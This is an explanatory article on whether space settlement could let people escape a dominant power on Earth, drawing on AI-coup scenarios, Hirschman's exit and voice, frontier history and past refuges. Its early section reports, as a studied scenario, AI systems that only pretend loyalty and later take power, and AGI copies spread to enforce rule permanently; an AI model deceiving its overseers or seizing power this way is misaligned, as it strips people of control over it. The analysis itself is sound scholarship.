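# Space settlement as an escape from a dominant power on Earth

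## What would it mean to escape a dominant power by leaving Earth?

Space settlement means founding lasting human communities away from Earth, whether in orbit, on the Moon or Mars, in free-floating artificial habitats, or around other stars. Nobody has founded one yet. By November 2025, successive crews had lived aboard the International Space Station continuously for 25 years. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) counts that record among the foundations for going further, but all of those crews depended on supplies from Earth.

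People have argued for space settlement on scientific and commercial grounds, and as insurance against a disaster on Earth. There is also a political argument, that a community that rejects whoever rules Earth might move out of the ruler's reach. This argument matters most when the ruler is a dominant power, meaning a state, company, group or AI system that no rival on Earth can resist or remove. People can flee an ordinary tyranny by crossing a border, but a dominant power would either rule both sides of every border or have neighbours too weak to protect refugees, so people could escape it only by leaving Earth. Neither such a power nor such a settlement exists, so most claims about a contest between them rest on argument, physics and historical analogy.

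### How AI could make one power dominant

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently capable AI would end this dependence. It was published by Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI. In the paper's account, a ruler could replace soldiers with autonomous weapons and robots, and officials and striking workers with AI systems, all of them loyal to one person or a small circle. Even the ruler's original accomplices would become dispensable. The same systems could monitor and censor the population and identify opponents.

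The numbers behind this are projections. The three think that if AI systems match the human brain's efficiency by 2030, AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 after mass production. They acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. They also consider that the AI systems might only pretend to be loyal and later take power themselves, in which case the dominant power would not be human.

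Whoever controls one country is still far from controlling Earth, but AI-driven growth could close the gap. Once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress may accelerate in an "intelligence explosion", and a small early lead could widen until no rival can catch up. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and expects one country or alliance to end up far stronger than all others. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of that essay, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

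The assumption that the dominant power will keep its lead is the weakest part of this scenario. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an AI model with strong hacking abilities, argues that new AI capabilities have so far spread rapidly, and that comparable ones will reach competitors and eventually openly available models. If that continues, a lasting monopoly looks less likely, but politics would not necessarily be safer, because a smaller group of conspirators could then disrupt a state.

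### Why such rule might not end

Earlier tyrannies ended when the tyrant died, the heirs wanted something else, the subjects rebelled, an invention upset the old order, or a foreign army invaded. MacAskill concludes that advanced technology could make each of these less likely to end a tyranny.

Death might no longer limit a ruler's hold on power if medicine defeats ageing or if the ruler trains an AI to be a close copy of his own mind. MacAskill's example is a Stalin of the 1950s who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Successors also become predictable once most new minds are AI systems, since their designers choose what they want. A regime whose population was designed to approve of it would not need a secret police.

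He describes a way to make rules outlast their makers using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. The ruler trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives it authority over the military and police machines. The ruler stores copies in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. From time to time, the system reloads the original version to check whether the working versions have drifted. Invention stops causing upheavals if civilisation has already discovered nearly everything there is to discover, and a ruler of the whole world has no foreign enemies.

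Writers call the result lock-in, meaning that particular rulers, rules or values become very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill finds the word awkward because it suggests that nobody could change course, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in charge could but never will. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and predictably make that future better or worse.

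A ruler could acquire some of these tools later. Suppose a world government can secure itself for only ten years. If it uses those ten years to secure itself for the next twenty, those twenty to secure itself for the next forty, and so on, it can stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it implies that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

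No regime in recorded history has lasted like this, which is evidence against the idea that one could. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. The comparison shows only that long turmoil can end. The reason to expect it to end soon has to come from the listed technologies, but nobody has yet used any of them to hold a state together permanently, and he says he is not confident they will arrive.

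If outside rivals are one of the few things that could still unsettle a locked-in regime, the regime has a motive to stop an independent settlement before it becomes a rival. People who fear lock-in may also want to hold settlement back, because settling space could itself be an irreversible decision. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* includes an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space among its options for postponing such decisions.

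### Exit, voice and the restraint of rulers

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to disappoints them. They can use voice, by staying and complaining in the hope of improving things, or exit, by going elsewhere. His 1970 book applied this contrast mostly to firms and other organisations, and Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied it to governments. For space settlement, exit means leaving a political order and living beyond its effective control. Voice would include voting, protest, strikes and rebellion. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, a later formal version of the scheme, treats both as forms of power, since people use power either to influence others or to escape others' influence.

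The possibility of exit can protect people who never leave. Hirschman collects several eighteenth-century versions of this idea. Montesquieu admired the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad invisibly, because it made sudden confiscation pointless and so pushed princes to govern better. Adam Smith observed that a landowner cannot carry off his land, while an owner of capital who faces a prying tax collector can take his money to another country, along with the employment it supported. Turgot applied the same reasoning to people, writing in 1778 that the refuge open in America would oblige European governments to be just. A ruler who expects harsh treatment to drive away taxpayers and workers has a reason to avoid it, and if he does, few will leave.

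In practice, emigration has affected the states people leave in different ways. Nineteenth-century European governments let people leave freely, and many potential socialists and anarchists did. Hirschman cites a statistical study of Italy before the First World War that linked higher emigration to a lower socialist vote. He suspects that losing these people made it safer for governments to give the vote to those who stayed. But he also thinks it obvious that the departure of dissenters strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run, and notes that many such regimes have expelled their enemies. States hurt by emigration have responded in different ways. Ireland, alarmed by emigration in the 1950s, adopted an economic plan to give people reasons to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall to stop its citizens from leaving.

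In every one of these cases, the ruler wanted the taxes, the labour, or at least the silence of the people leaving. AI would weaken the older argument about exit mainly by reducing this need. A ruler with an automated workforce and an automated army loses almost nothing when a dissatisfied engineer leaves for Mars, so threatening to leave would not win better treatment for anyone on Earth. The ruler would also have less reason to stop people from leaving in order to keep their labour. Exit would still offer a refuge to those who go, and the ruler would still worry about what they might become.

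Hirschman also describes societies in which exit worked so well that no state formed. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss reported that among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who disliked a chief joined another band. This required thinly populated land and the absence of a strong neighbour, and Hirschman adds that such societies proved no match for the centralised states that arose elsewhere. Space has plenty of empty room, but it is much less clear whether settlers there would be safe from a dominant power on Earth.

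### Where settlers could go

The candidates differ greatly in their distance from Earth. The figures below are standard astronomy. Travel times within the solar system assume chemical rockets on fuel-saving routes. The ranges arise because the planets and asteroids move relative to Earth.

| Destination | Distance from Earth | Travel time | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | about 400 km | hours | about a thousandth of a second |
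| Moon | about 384,000 km | about 3 days | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 6 to 9 months | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Main-belt asteroids | about 165 to 640 million km | 1 to 2 years, often more | 9 to 36 minutes |
| Free-floating habitats | wherever the builders put them | days near the Moon, years in the asteroid belt | about a second to tens of minutes |
| Nearest star | 4.2 light years | about 42 years at a tenth of light speed; about 75,000 at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe | 4.2 years |

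Free-floating habitats are the least familiar option, but one of the oldest. The scientist J. D. Bernal proposed them in 1929. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) recounts that he imagined globes of twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants each, in radio contact with Earth and one another, and able to maintain themselves and build more globes. He expected the globes to diverge according to their colonists' tendencies, as a dissenter would hope, but also to compete for sunlight and asteroid material.

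The delays in the last column of the table limit how closely a power on Earth could control a settlement. Radio travels at the speed of light, and no technology will shorten the delay. An official on Earth can hold a slightly halting conversation with someone on the Moon, but a question to Mars and its answer take 6 to 44 minutes, so nobody on Earth can steer a machine there in real time. This would give settlers real protection against a human empire, but less against a power with advanced AI, which can send machines that make their own decisions. MacAskill imagines small spacecraft that carry an AGI to other stars, build an industrial base there and only then set up a radio array to listen for further instructions.

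### Three degrees of independence

Distance alone says little about whether a settlement can stand up to anyone. A supplied outpost is a base that dies, or has to evacuate, if deliveries from Earth stop. It may be permanent and comfortable, and its residents may think of themselves as free, but whoever controls the deliveries can give them orders. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, offers a simple measure of how long such a place could hold out. For each essential item, take the usable stock *S*, subtract the minimum the settlement must keep, *S*<sub>min</sub>, and divide by the net rate of loss *D*:

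endurance = (*S* − *S*<sub>min</sub>) / *D*

An outpost that has 300 tonnes of a material above its minimum and loses one tonne a day can last 300 days. The material that reaches its minimum first sets the limit for the whole outpost, so a base with ten years of food but three months of air filters can last only three months.

A self-sufficient settlement can survive and replace its own equipment indefinitely without deliveries. Its *D* is zero for everything indispensable, including the machines needed to make other machines. It must also replace its people by raising healthy children who can have children in turn. It may still trade with Earth, as long as it can stop. Turyshev thinks that habitats that can recover from failures and pilot plants for local resources are credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years, given sustained investment. He writes that the completion of full independence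 "cannot yet be dated".

The philosopher Toby Ord calls a settlement of the highest degree "totipotent", after the biological term for a cell that can grow into a complete organism. Such a settlement is independent and self-sustaining, and could in time achieve anything that humanity on Earth could. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes something similar, a base at another star that might grow into "a new bastion of civilization". A self-sufficient settlement may not be totipotent. Ten thousand people in sealed tunnels might keep themselves alive for centuries but never have the materials, energy or numbers to become anything more.

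### What would count as getting away

To escape a dominant power, settlers must meet several conditions, and strength in one does not make up for failure in another. They must be able to leave Earth, which whoever controls the rockets could prevent. They must survive without supplies from the power they have left. They must control their own machines, because a habitat runs on software, and a hidden instruction in it could let the power take control without invading. They must be able to resist blockades, threats and attacks. They also need room to grow, because the power's machines could take every useful asteroid around a settlement even after it becomes independent.

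The remaining test is whether settlers have a recognised legal right to the place where they live and to the things they make there. A settlement that no power can reach could do without that recognition, and a dominant power could ignore any treaty it had signed. Law matters most before either side is that strong, when settlers still need licences, insurers, trading partners and allies, and when the existing ban on territorial claims in space could count against them.

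Whether an escape succeeds also depends on who or what is escaping. A few hundred people might get away in a handful of ships, leaving some eight billion others behind. Moving a large population would take generations. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites a study of food production on Mars by Cannon and Britt, which estimates that a colony would need at least one hundred years to be able to feed a million settlers. A million is about one in eight thousand of the people now alive.

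A set of values could leave Earth with very few people, or with none if AI systems carry it, and MacAskill regards the persistence of values as much more important than the persistence of any particular person or regime. But values can be lost even if every ship arrives safely. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Ord's view that tyranny and the locking-in of bad values are "correlated across different planets", so that trouble on one makes trouble on the others somewhat more likely. Ideas can spread between planets by radio alone. The same essay doubts that misaligned AI would spread to other worlds as surely as Ord believes, because a transmission also needs a receiver. Even without radio contact, later generations might abandon the founders' values. If Bernal was right that the globes would come to differ from one another, each could differ just as much from the people who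 built it.

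## Would settlers in space be freer?

Settlers who escaped a dominant power would still live under somebody's rules. Advocates of space settlement have long expected those rules to be less strict than the ones left behind, mostly based on the history of the American West. No space settlement exists to test this, so the argument depends on whether the things that made people freer on the frontier would also do so where people must make their own air, water and shelter.

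### The frontier as a source of freedom

The idea that a frontier makes people freer goes back to the historian Frederick Jackson Turner's 1893 paper, *The Significance of the Frontier in American History*. The 1890 census had reported that the United States no longer had a continuous frontier line. Turner argued that the moving frontier and the free land beyond it explained American democracy better than anything inherited from Europe. He reasoned that anyone who could take up land could make a living from it, and that "economic power secures political power". The western states that joined the Union in the early nineteenth century gave the vote widely, and older states that were losing people to them felt pressure to do the same. In another passage, reprinted in *Frontier Thesis (excerpt)* (2010), Turner called the frontier a "gate of escape" and said that men would not accept low wages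 in the East while they could leave for free land. This is Hirschman's point that the possibility of exit can protect people who never use it.

Later writers drew different lessons from this story. Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who popularised large orbiting habitats in the 1970s, wanted many small communities. In a line Bunk quotes from *The High Frontier*, he hoped that talented people could again "create their own small worlds of home and family". The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that new civilisations depend on small groups being able to escape their neighbours and governments. In *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* (1994), the engineer Robert Zubrin put his hopes in Mars's distance from Earth and a shortage of workers there.

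In an essay for Cato Unbound (2009), the investor Peter Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and that libertarians should look for an escape from politics "in all its forms". He considered the internet, floating settlements at sea and outer space. He thought space offered the most room, but did not expect a libertarian future there before the second half of this century. Cato Unbound's *Teaching and Doing Depend on Each Other* (2009), a reply to the debate, said a settlement was attractive because it could be home to a "self-selected few", who would not have to persuade everybody else.

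### Free land and scarce labour

Turner quotes an 1837 settlers' guide that describes the first pioneers. A pioneer needed a horse, a cow and one or two pigs. He lived on wild vegetation and game, paid no rent and felt as independent as a lord. He could live this way because the land supplied most of what he needed for free.

Mars has about as much surface area as Earth has dry land, but nobody could survive on it unprotected for more than a few minutes. Sealed, heated and shielded space with a working air supply would be scarce, and somebody would have to build and maintain it. A family could own a thousand square kilometres of Martian desert and still depend entirely on the owner of the air plant. If economic power secures political power on Mars too, whoever owns the life-support machines would have the advantage. Free land would make settlers independent, as it did in Turner's account,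 only if life support became cheap and simple enough for a household to own and repair.

The argument that scarce labour would make settlers freer applies better to space. Zubrin predicted that nothing on Mars would be "more precious" than human labour time, so employers would pay workers more and treat them better than on Earth. Transport would be expensive and the population small, so a skilled person would be hard to replace.

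But an employer who is short of workers has a reason to keep them by force as well as to pay them. The same American colonies that offered high wages to free workers also brought in indentured servants and enslaved Africans. Free workers gained from the shortage because they could quit. One writer who in 1997 promised high wages and little bureaucracy on Mars has since withdrawn the prediction, admitting in The UnPopulist's *Oligarchs in Bed with Autocrats Would Kill the Prospects for Liberalism* (2025) to having given too little thought to settlers' inability to leave a badly run colony.

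Automation could also take away the bargaining power that settlers would get from a labour shortage. Zubrin credits the American labour shortage with driving the invention of labour-saving machinery, and he expects Martians to be even more inventive. The obvious labour-saving machines are now robots and AI systems, and settlers who built enough of them would no longer be short of labour.

### Distance and a choice of communities

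On the frontier, distance weakened government. Turner recalls that George III tried in 1763 to forbid settlement beyond the sources of the rivers flowing into the Atlantic, but people went anyway. Zubrin rejects the ocean floor and Antarctica as sites for a new society because, with modern transport, "the cops are too close". He also rejects the Moon because it has so little hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen that settlers would have to import most of the material for their crops. According to Slashdot's *Robert Zubrin Makes 'The Case For Space'*, he argues in his 2019 book *The Case for Space* that a large population away from Earth would make it harder for a global tyranny with modern surveillance to cover everyone.

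Moving to space helps settlers escape a dominant power on Earth only if they can live without Earth. According to The UnPopulist, Zubrin himself does not think a Mars settlement could.

AI from Earth may follow settlers and police them. In a 2025 interview excerpted in New Savanna (2025), Thiel said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told Elon Musk that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars. In Thiel's account, Musk took years to absorb this. Gizmodo quotes Thiel as saying that by 2024 Musk believed "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I." would follow settlers there, and had stopped believing in Mars as a political project. These are Thiel's recollections of private conversations. UnHerd (2025) notes, however, that Musk was still publicly describing Mars as essential to the survival of civilisation.

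Distance also keeps help away, since a settler with a grievance against the settlement's own rulers would be months from any outside court or rescuer. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who has written extensively about liberty in space, counts distance among the causes of tyranny. In his *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny*, he warns that the vast scale of space encourages "social isolation and autarky", autarky being an economy closed to the outside.

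Zubrin argues that Martian cities will be free because they will compete for immigrants. In his 2024 book on Mars, quoted in Darwinian Conservatism's *Can a City on Mars Secure Life, Liberty* (2024), he says that tyranny there is impossible "because no one would move there". Free cities would grow while the others died out. This would put real pressure on any city that needed newcomers and could not hide its conditions from people on Earth.

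Space settlement would do much less for the freedom of people who had already arrived than for those leaving Earth. A settlement can become tyrannical after people have moved in. To leave, a resident would need a vehicle, permission to board and another settlement with enough air to take them in, and the planets line up well for a return from Mars to Earth only about every 26 months. Children born in a settlement would not have chosen to live there. A despotic government on Earth could also found its own settlement and decide who goes. Crawford (2022) records in *Brightening the Skies* that Cockell raised this possibility in reply to a talk by Zubrin. Leaving one of O'Neill's habitats would be easier than leaving Mars, since many habitats could float close together and moving between them would take little energy. Even so, residents would have a choice only if the habitats had different owners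 and accepted one another's emigrants.

Selection is the weakest of these mechanisms in the early decades. Whoever pays for the first ships will choose the passengers, and will probably look for good health, technical skill and a willingness to work under orders. A reader of the Darwinian Conservatism post objected that only the rich, or people picked by rich organisations, would go, which "probably won't be selecting for Daniel Boone types". A group of committed dissenters with its own ship could avoid this, at least for the first generation.

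### Was the frontier ever empty?

Many nations already governed themselves in the New World, which Zubrin describes as a place with "no established ruling institutions". Turner's paper mentions trading posts built on the sites of Indian villages, and settled areas that surrounded Indian areas. The land was free to settlers because governments took it from its inhabitants. Bunk reports that professional historians have largely moved on from Turner's thesis, although space advocates still repeat it.

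Nobody lives on the Moon or Mars, so advocates can say that this frontier really is empty, but an empty place is not yet territory. The Moon is a light that everyone can use, a store of minerals, and for some communities an ancestor or a divine being. Before anyone could own a piece of it and keep others out, somebody would have to define it as a surface divided into plots and enforce that definition. In the sixteenth century, the English adventurer Humphrey Gilbert granted huge tracts of North America that he had never seen. He died on the way home from his first voyage, but others could go on to defend the property claims his grants had created.

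On this view, the empty frontier is invented before it is settled, and the founders of exit projects make new territory in order to govern it. A company that turned vacuum into living space could argue that it should run that space, and settlers would arrive to find a ruling institution already in place. They might still be able to govern themselves, but Zubrin's comparison can no longer rely on the assumption that an uninhabited place has no rulers.

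### Who controls the air

Cockell argued the opposite in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008). He holds that lethal surroundings will force settlers to accept more safety rules than people need anywhere on Earth, even at the poles. The settlers will also depend on one another so heavily that anyone who wants to control them will have the means. He suspects that the laws needed to protect freedom would be so extensive that they could become a kind of despotism. He concludes that the openness of space could nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive".

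Oxygen is his main example. A government on Earth can seize food or cut off electricity, but nobody has to produce the air, so a dissident can leave town and still breathe. In a sealed habitat, the air comes from equipment that somebody operates. The operators could ration supplies, lock a connecting door or refuse to issue a spacesuit, and they could usually get their way just by threatening to. Many of these powers would also have legitimate uses. A safety officer has good reason to inspect homes and monitor every room for leaks, but a ruler could order the same measures to silence a critic and claim they were for safety.

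A ruler's power to cut off the air has limits. Neighbours share their air, so cutting it off would kill the obedient along with the rebellious. The ruler would also lose workers whom the settlement might need to survive. The technicians who run the oxygen plant could use their control of it to threaten the ruler, so a government would try hard to staff the plant with loyal people or automate it.

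Cockell takes a more moderate position in a later summary of his book *Interplanetary Liberty* (Cockell 2022). He says that central power in a settlement is inevitable and even beneficial, since anarchy would be disastrous where everyone could die at once. He does not think that tyranny is inevitable, but he advises planning as if it will emerge. His evidence for the pressure to conform comes partly from Israeli kibbutzim and Scottish islands, where people also rely closely on their neighbours. These examples can show social pressure, but not what a ruler could do with a monopoly on life support, because nobody there controlled the air and people could leave.

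### Ships and pirates

Daniel Deudney, an international relations scholar better known for arguing that expansion into space makes catastrophe more likely, also predicts in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that settlements will be despotic. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* says that he gives the subject only a couple of pages and relies mainly on how people have governed ships. "Ships are never governed as democracies", he writes, because keeping the machine working limits everyone's rights. A ship's crew survives only if everyone coordinates their work, and an emergency leaves no time for a vote. People in a space habitat would live under these conditions permanently.

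The reviewer answers that eighteenth-century pirate ships were democratic. Many pirate crews did elect their captains, remove them when dissatisfied and live by written articles that everyone had agreed to. Merchant crews sailed the same kinds of ship through the same storms, yet their captains ruled like autocrats, so the ship alone cannot explain the difference. Ownership explains more of it, because merchant captains worked for owners on shore who wanted someone to protect their property from the crew. Pirates had stolen their ships and had no owners to satisfy.

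The example disproves Deudney's "never" and suggests that settlers who own their habitat have a better chance of governing it than settlers who live in someone else's. It does not show that such an arrangement would last. Pirate crews were small and stayed together for months or a few years. Their members could slip away in port, and their captains could not shut off the air.

Deudney also fears for freedom on Earth. Crawford explains Deudney's reasoning that a government facing armed rivals in space would have a reason to concentrate power and restrict its citizens, while a world government with no outside enemies would not. If Deudney is right, life could become harsher for those who stay when others leave, contrary to Turner's idea of a gate of escape.

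### Three kinds of authoritarian settlement

The political scientist Julian Waller, in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, thinks authoritarian rule is far more likely than democracy in the first permanent settlements. He uses "authoritarian" in a technical sense, for any system in which the people do not choose their leaders in competitive elections with broad suffrage, so rule by a mild and popular governor appointed from Earth would count.

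Waller gives three reasons to doubt that settlers would be freer. First, settlements will begin as missions, and missions have commanders. Even democratic countries do not run their military bases or exploration crews by election. Second, if a company is in charge instead, it will bring its own hierarchy, which would start to work like a government far from any state. Third, Waller applies Hirschman's scheme of exit, voice and loyalty. Residents cannot leave, and open disagreement looks dangerous where a mistake can kill everyone, so most people will keep quiet and stay loyal. Waller derives three models from these pressures, and they could also mix.

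| Model | What it grows out of | Who decides | Comparisons Waller draws | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarised authoritarianism | The command structure of the first mission, extended to nearly every job | A small group of officers under a single chain of command | Frederick the Great's Prussia; large American bases abroad | Replacing leaders, and fitting a whole society into crew roles |
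| Exclusive oligarchy | The habits of a sponsoring company | A closed council of senior officers in the settlement | Venice; the early trading companies | The council tends to choose its own successors |
| Vocational corporatism | Demands for a say from educated settlers who are hard to replace | An executive that negotiates with delegates from each profession | Medieval guilds; corporatist states of the twentieth century | Delegates have a voice but little power to decide |

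Waller considers oligarchy the most plausible model for the coming decades. Vocational corporatism is the model in which the labour scarcity Zubrin describes has some effect. Waller agrees that workers gain bargaining power "where labor is skilled and people are scarce", but he expects them to be consulted, not to gain the power to dismiss a government.

His forecast covers only settlements of tens or hundreds of people, sent by a major state or a rich company for prestige, research or profit. He sets aside emigrants and ideological communities because he thinks they will need better technology. He allows that such groups might found democracies, though he also mentions theocracies and party-states. They too would have no way to leave. A group fleeing a dominant power belongs in this less certain category. It would have no sponsor to install a commander, but a shared cause can make people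 intolerant of dissent, and fear of pursuit would give its leaders a constant excuse for emergency rule.

### The company town

In a company town, one firm is both employer and landlord, and often shopkeeper too, so workers who quarrel with their boss may lose their homes along with their wages. The UnPopulist describes how Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's book *A City on Mars* applies this idea to space by imagining "Muskow", a Musk-built city with a monopoly on housing, food and oxygen. A dismissed worker on Earth could at least walk to another town, but one in Muskow would depend on the firm to leave, because it would also own the door and the only ship.

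Musk has said that Mars should be a direct democracy, and the terms of service of Starlink, his satellite company, have described Mars as a free planet over which no government on Earth has authority. He has suggested that people could borrow the fare and pay it off by working there. Direct democracy would do little for a voter who owed an employer for the journey and relied on that employer for air. Scientific American's *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies* asks how employers who resist oversight on Earth would behave where settlers had little hope of redress.

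In the fictional part of *The High Frontier*, even O'Neill puts his small worlds under the jurisdiction of a multinational energy corporation. One resident reports that the company keeps them on a fairly loose rein while profits stay high, since it does not want another Boston Tea Party. The resident is free from Earth's governments, but the company could tighten its control whenever profits fell.

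### Dividing control of life support

Cockell thinks engineers can reduce the danger. In the Space Settlement Progress interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he proposes spreading oxygen production among many facilities and using several methods, including greenhouses. Every settlement would have to maintain enough capacity to keep its people alive, and private firms could compete to supply the rest. He also wants more than one company to provide transport. Residents chosen by lot would attend meetings about oxygen and water and publish reports, and safety officials would serve limited terms.

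Some of this is ordinary good practice, because a single breakdown could be disastrous in a habitat with only one oxygen plant. But safety and liberty can conflict. Cockell points out that cameras and microphones throughout a habitat help engineers watch for structural damage, but that a free settlement might want fewer of them. Ownership also matters, because a manager who controlled all five plants in a habitat could still withhold oxygen, even though the settlers would be protected if one pump broke.

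Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the cost. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so a thousand people need 840 kilograms. Suppose that *n* independent producers of equal size supply them, and that the settlement wants to survive even if *k* of them join forces and shut down. The remaining *n* − *k* must then meet the whole demand, so

total capacity needed = daily demand × *n* / (*n* − *k*)

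To withstand collusion by two of its five producers, the settlement must be able to make 1,400 kilograms a day, two-thirds more than it uses. With ten producers, 1,050 kilograms is enough to withstand collusion by two. Protection is therefore cheaper with many small producers, as long as small plants are not much less efficient than large ones. The scheme fails if every plant gets its power or its replacement parts from one supplier, because *n* is then effectively one.

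Cockell concedes that some systems will always lack a backup and that a determined despot with enough support can still take over. He claims only that a tyrant would have to defeat many safeguards instead of one. Liberty, he says, "is never cheap in resources", and a young settlement will be short of equipment and spare workers. The American Mind's *Bringing the American Way of Life to Space*, written after NASA's Artemis II mission around the Moon, also calls for modular and redundant life support, and warns that early designs tend to persist for generations. The early years may therefore matter most, even though settlers will then be least able to divide control.

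Spreading people over many habitats would make it harder for anyone to rule the whole solar system, because signal delays would force each habitat to make its own decisions and no central authority could cut off everyone's air at once. But it would change nothing inside any single habitat. Each one could have its own petty tyrant, or they could all run on software controlled by one owner.

### A protector from outside

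Crawford, a planetary scientist, proposes that every settlement belong from its foundation to a federal government, extending across the solar system, that protects individual rights in a way local rulers cannot easily overturn. His model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming totalitarian. Against Zubrin, he argues that most immigrants to America moved to a country that already had a working constitution, and that far fewer might have come to a group of warring states. But the United States did not reliably protect individual rights. Its constitution allowed slavery in many states until the 1860s, and for much of the following century southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

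A federation with authority over space settlements could protect settlers from local tyrants, but it poses a problem for people fleeing a dominant power on Earth. An outside government strong enough to remove a tyrant is also strong enough to overrule the settlement, and if the dominant power controls the federation, the settlers are back under the authority they left. If they refuse all outside authority, nobody outside can step in when their own leaders turn on them. Settlers may have to give up some independence from Earth to protect their freedom within the settlement, or the reverse.

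## What became of dissenters who fled to remote places on Earth?

Many people have fled a government by going where it could barely reach them, though nobody has yet done so by leaving Earth. Norse settlers began moving to Iceland around 870, and later Icelanders remembered some of them as refugees from Harald Fairhair, the king who was uniting Norway. From about 1605, Africans escaping slavery on Brazil's sugar plantations built Palmares, a group of settlements in the forest. English Protestants who had broken with the Church of England founded Plymouth, in what is now Massachusetts, in 1620. Dutch-speaking farmers, the Boers, began leaving Britain's Cape Colony in 1835 and set up republics in the interior of southern Africa. The Mormons, whose neighbours had driven them out of Missouri and Illinois, reached Utah in 1847. In 1972, a syndicate led by an American property developer proclaimed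 the Republic of Minerva on a reef in the South Pacific.

Each of these groups went somewhere remote to live by its own rules, though not all were fleeing oppression. One of the Boers' grievances, for example, was that Britain had abolished slavery. The hill peoples of Southeast Asia also belong in the comparison, although they arrived over many centuries and never formed one unified community.

| Refuge | Journey and funding | What people lived on | Time beyond outside control | What ended it |
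|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Settlers' own ships, from about 870 | Livestock, fish, walrus | About 390 years, to 1262–64 | Feuding chieftains turned to Norway's king |
| Palmares | Escape on foot, from about 1605 | Farming, hunting, trade with neighbours | About 90 years, to 1694 | A Portuguese colonial army |
| Plymouth | London investors; one ship in 1620 | Maize, fish, beaver pelts | About 70 years of local self-rule, to 1691 | A royal charter merged it into Massachusetts |
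| Boer republics | Families' own ox wagons, from 1835 | Cattle, sheep, hunting | Transvaal 1852–77 and 1881–1900; Orange Free State 1854–1900 | British conquest, complete in 1902 |
| Utah | Church funds and soldiers' pay; wagons from 1847 | Irrigated crops, livestock | About 11 years, to 1858, then partial | US troops, a railway, laws against polygamy |
| Minerva | About 2,000 investors; dredged sand | Nothing local | 5 months in 1972 | A Tongan expedition |
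| Southeast Asian highlands | On foot, over about 2,000 years | Shifting plots, root crops | Centuries, to about 1950 in places | Roads, aircraft and modern armies |

The table counts the years in which a group ran its own affairs in practice, and some of these durations involve judgement. Plymouth's colonists never denied that the king of England was their sovereign. Utah belonged to Mexico when the Mormons arrived in July 1847, but Mexico ceded it to the United States in February 1848, so they spent only about six months legally outside the country they had left.

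### Paying for the journey

Icelandic settlers brought their households and animals in their own ships. The *Book of Settlements*, a medieval register, lists about 400 of the first settlers, according to Antonsson's *History*, a survey of the island's early centuries. Anyone who could fit out an ocean-going ship was already fairly rich and owed no sponsor anything on landing. The Boers also paid their own way. Families lived in their wagons while their herds walked alongside, and an estimated 12,000 to 15,000 people left the Cape this way.

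The Plymouth separatists could not afford a ship. London merchants paid for the voyage in return for a share of everything the colony earned over seven years. The merchants also filled the *Mayflower* with other recruits, so only about half of its 102 passengers were separatists. In 1626 the colonists agreed to buy the merchants out for £1,800. They were still paying off the debts in the 1640s, a generation after landing.

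The Mormons paid for part of their migration with money from the government they were leaving. About 500 of their men joined the US Army in 1846 to fight Mexico, and part of their pay went towards moving the rest. From 1849, a church fund lent poorer converts the fare and used their repayments to bring over more people.

The developer Michael Oliver raised money for Minerva from about 2,000 investors. History News Network reports that he first looked for a country willing to sell him an island, and settled for a reef when he found none. Runaways could reach Palmares without money, because the forest was within walking distance of the plantations. Thousands escaped there after 1630, while the Dutch and the Portuguese were fighting over the coast.

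Most of these rulers made little effort to stop people from leaving. Brazil's slaveholders were the main exception, because the people running away were their workforce. English officials also arrested some of the separatists when they first tried to leave for Holland in 1607. Britain let the Boers go but still claimed authority over them. The Cape of Good Hope Punishment Act of 1836 let the Cape's courts try British subjects for crimes committed anywhere south of the 25th parallel, although Britain had no police there to arrest them.

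### What they lived on

Every refuge that lasted more than a few months could feed itself from its surroundings, though sometimes barely. About half of the *Mayflower*'s passengers died in the first winter. The survivors built on the site of Patuxet, a Wampanoag village that an epidemic had emptied a few years earlier, and planted maize in fields its people had cleared. Tisquantum, a Patuxet man who had learned English after an English captain kidnapped him, showed them how. The colonists sold beaver pelts to pay their debts.

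Utah was too dry for ordinary farming, so the Mormons dug irrigation ditches as soon as they arrived. Icelanders lived mainly from grazing animals, but also fished and hunted. Antonsson describes recent evidence that the first generations hunted walrus for ivory and for hides that made good ship's rope, until they had nearly wiped the animals out. Their descendants could therefore no longer trade walrus products for foreign goods.

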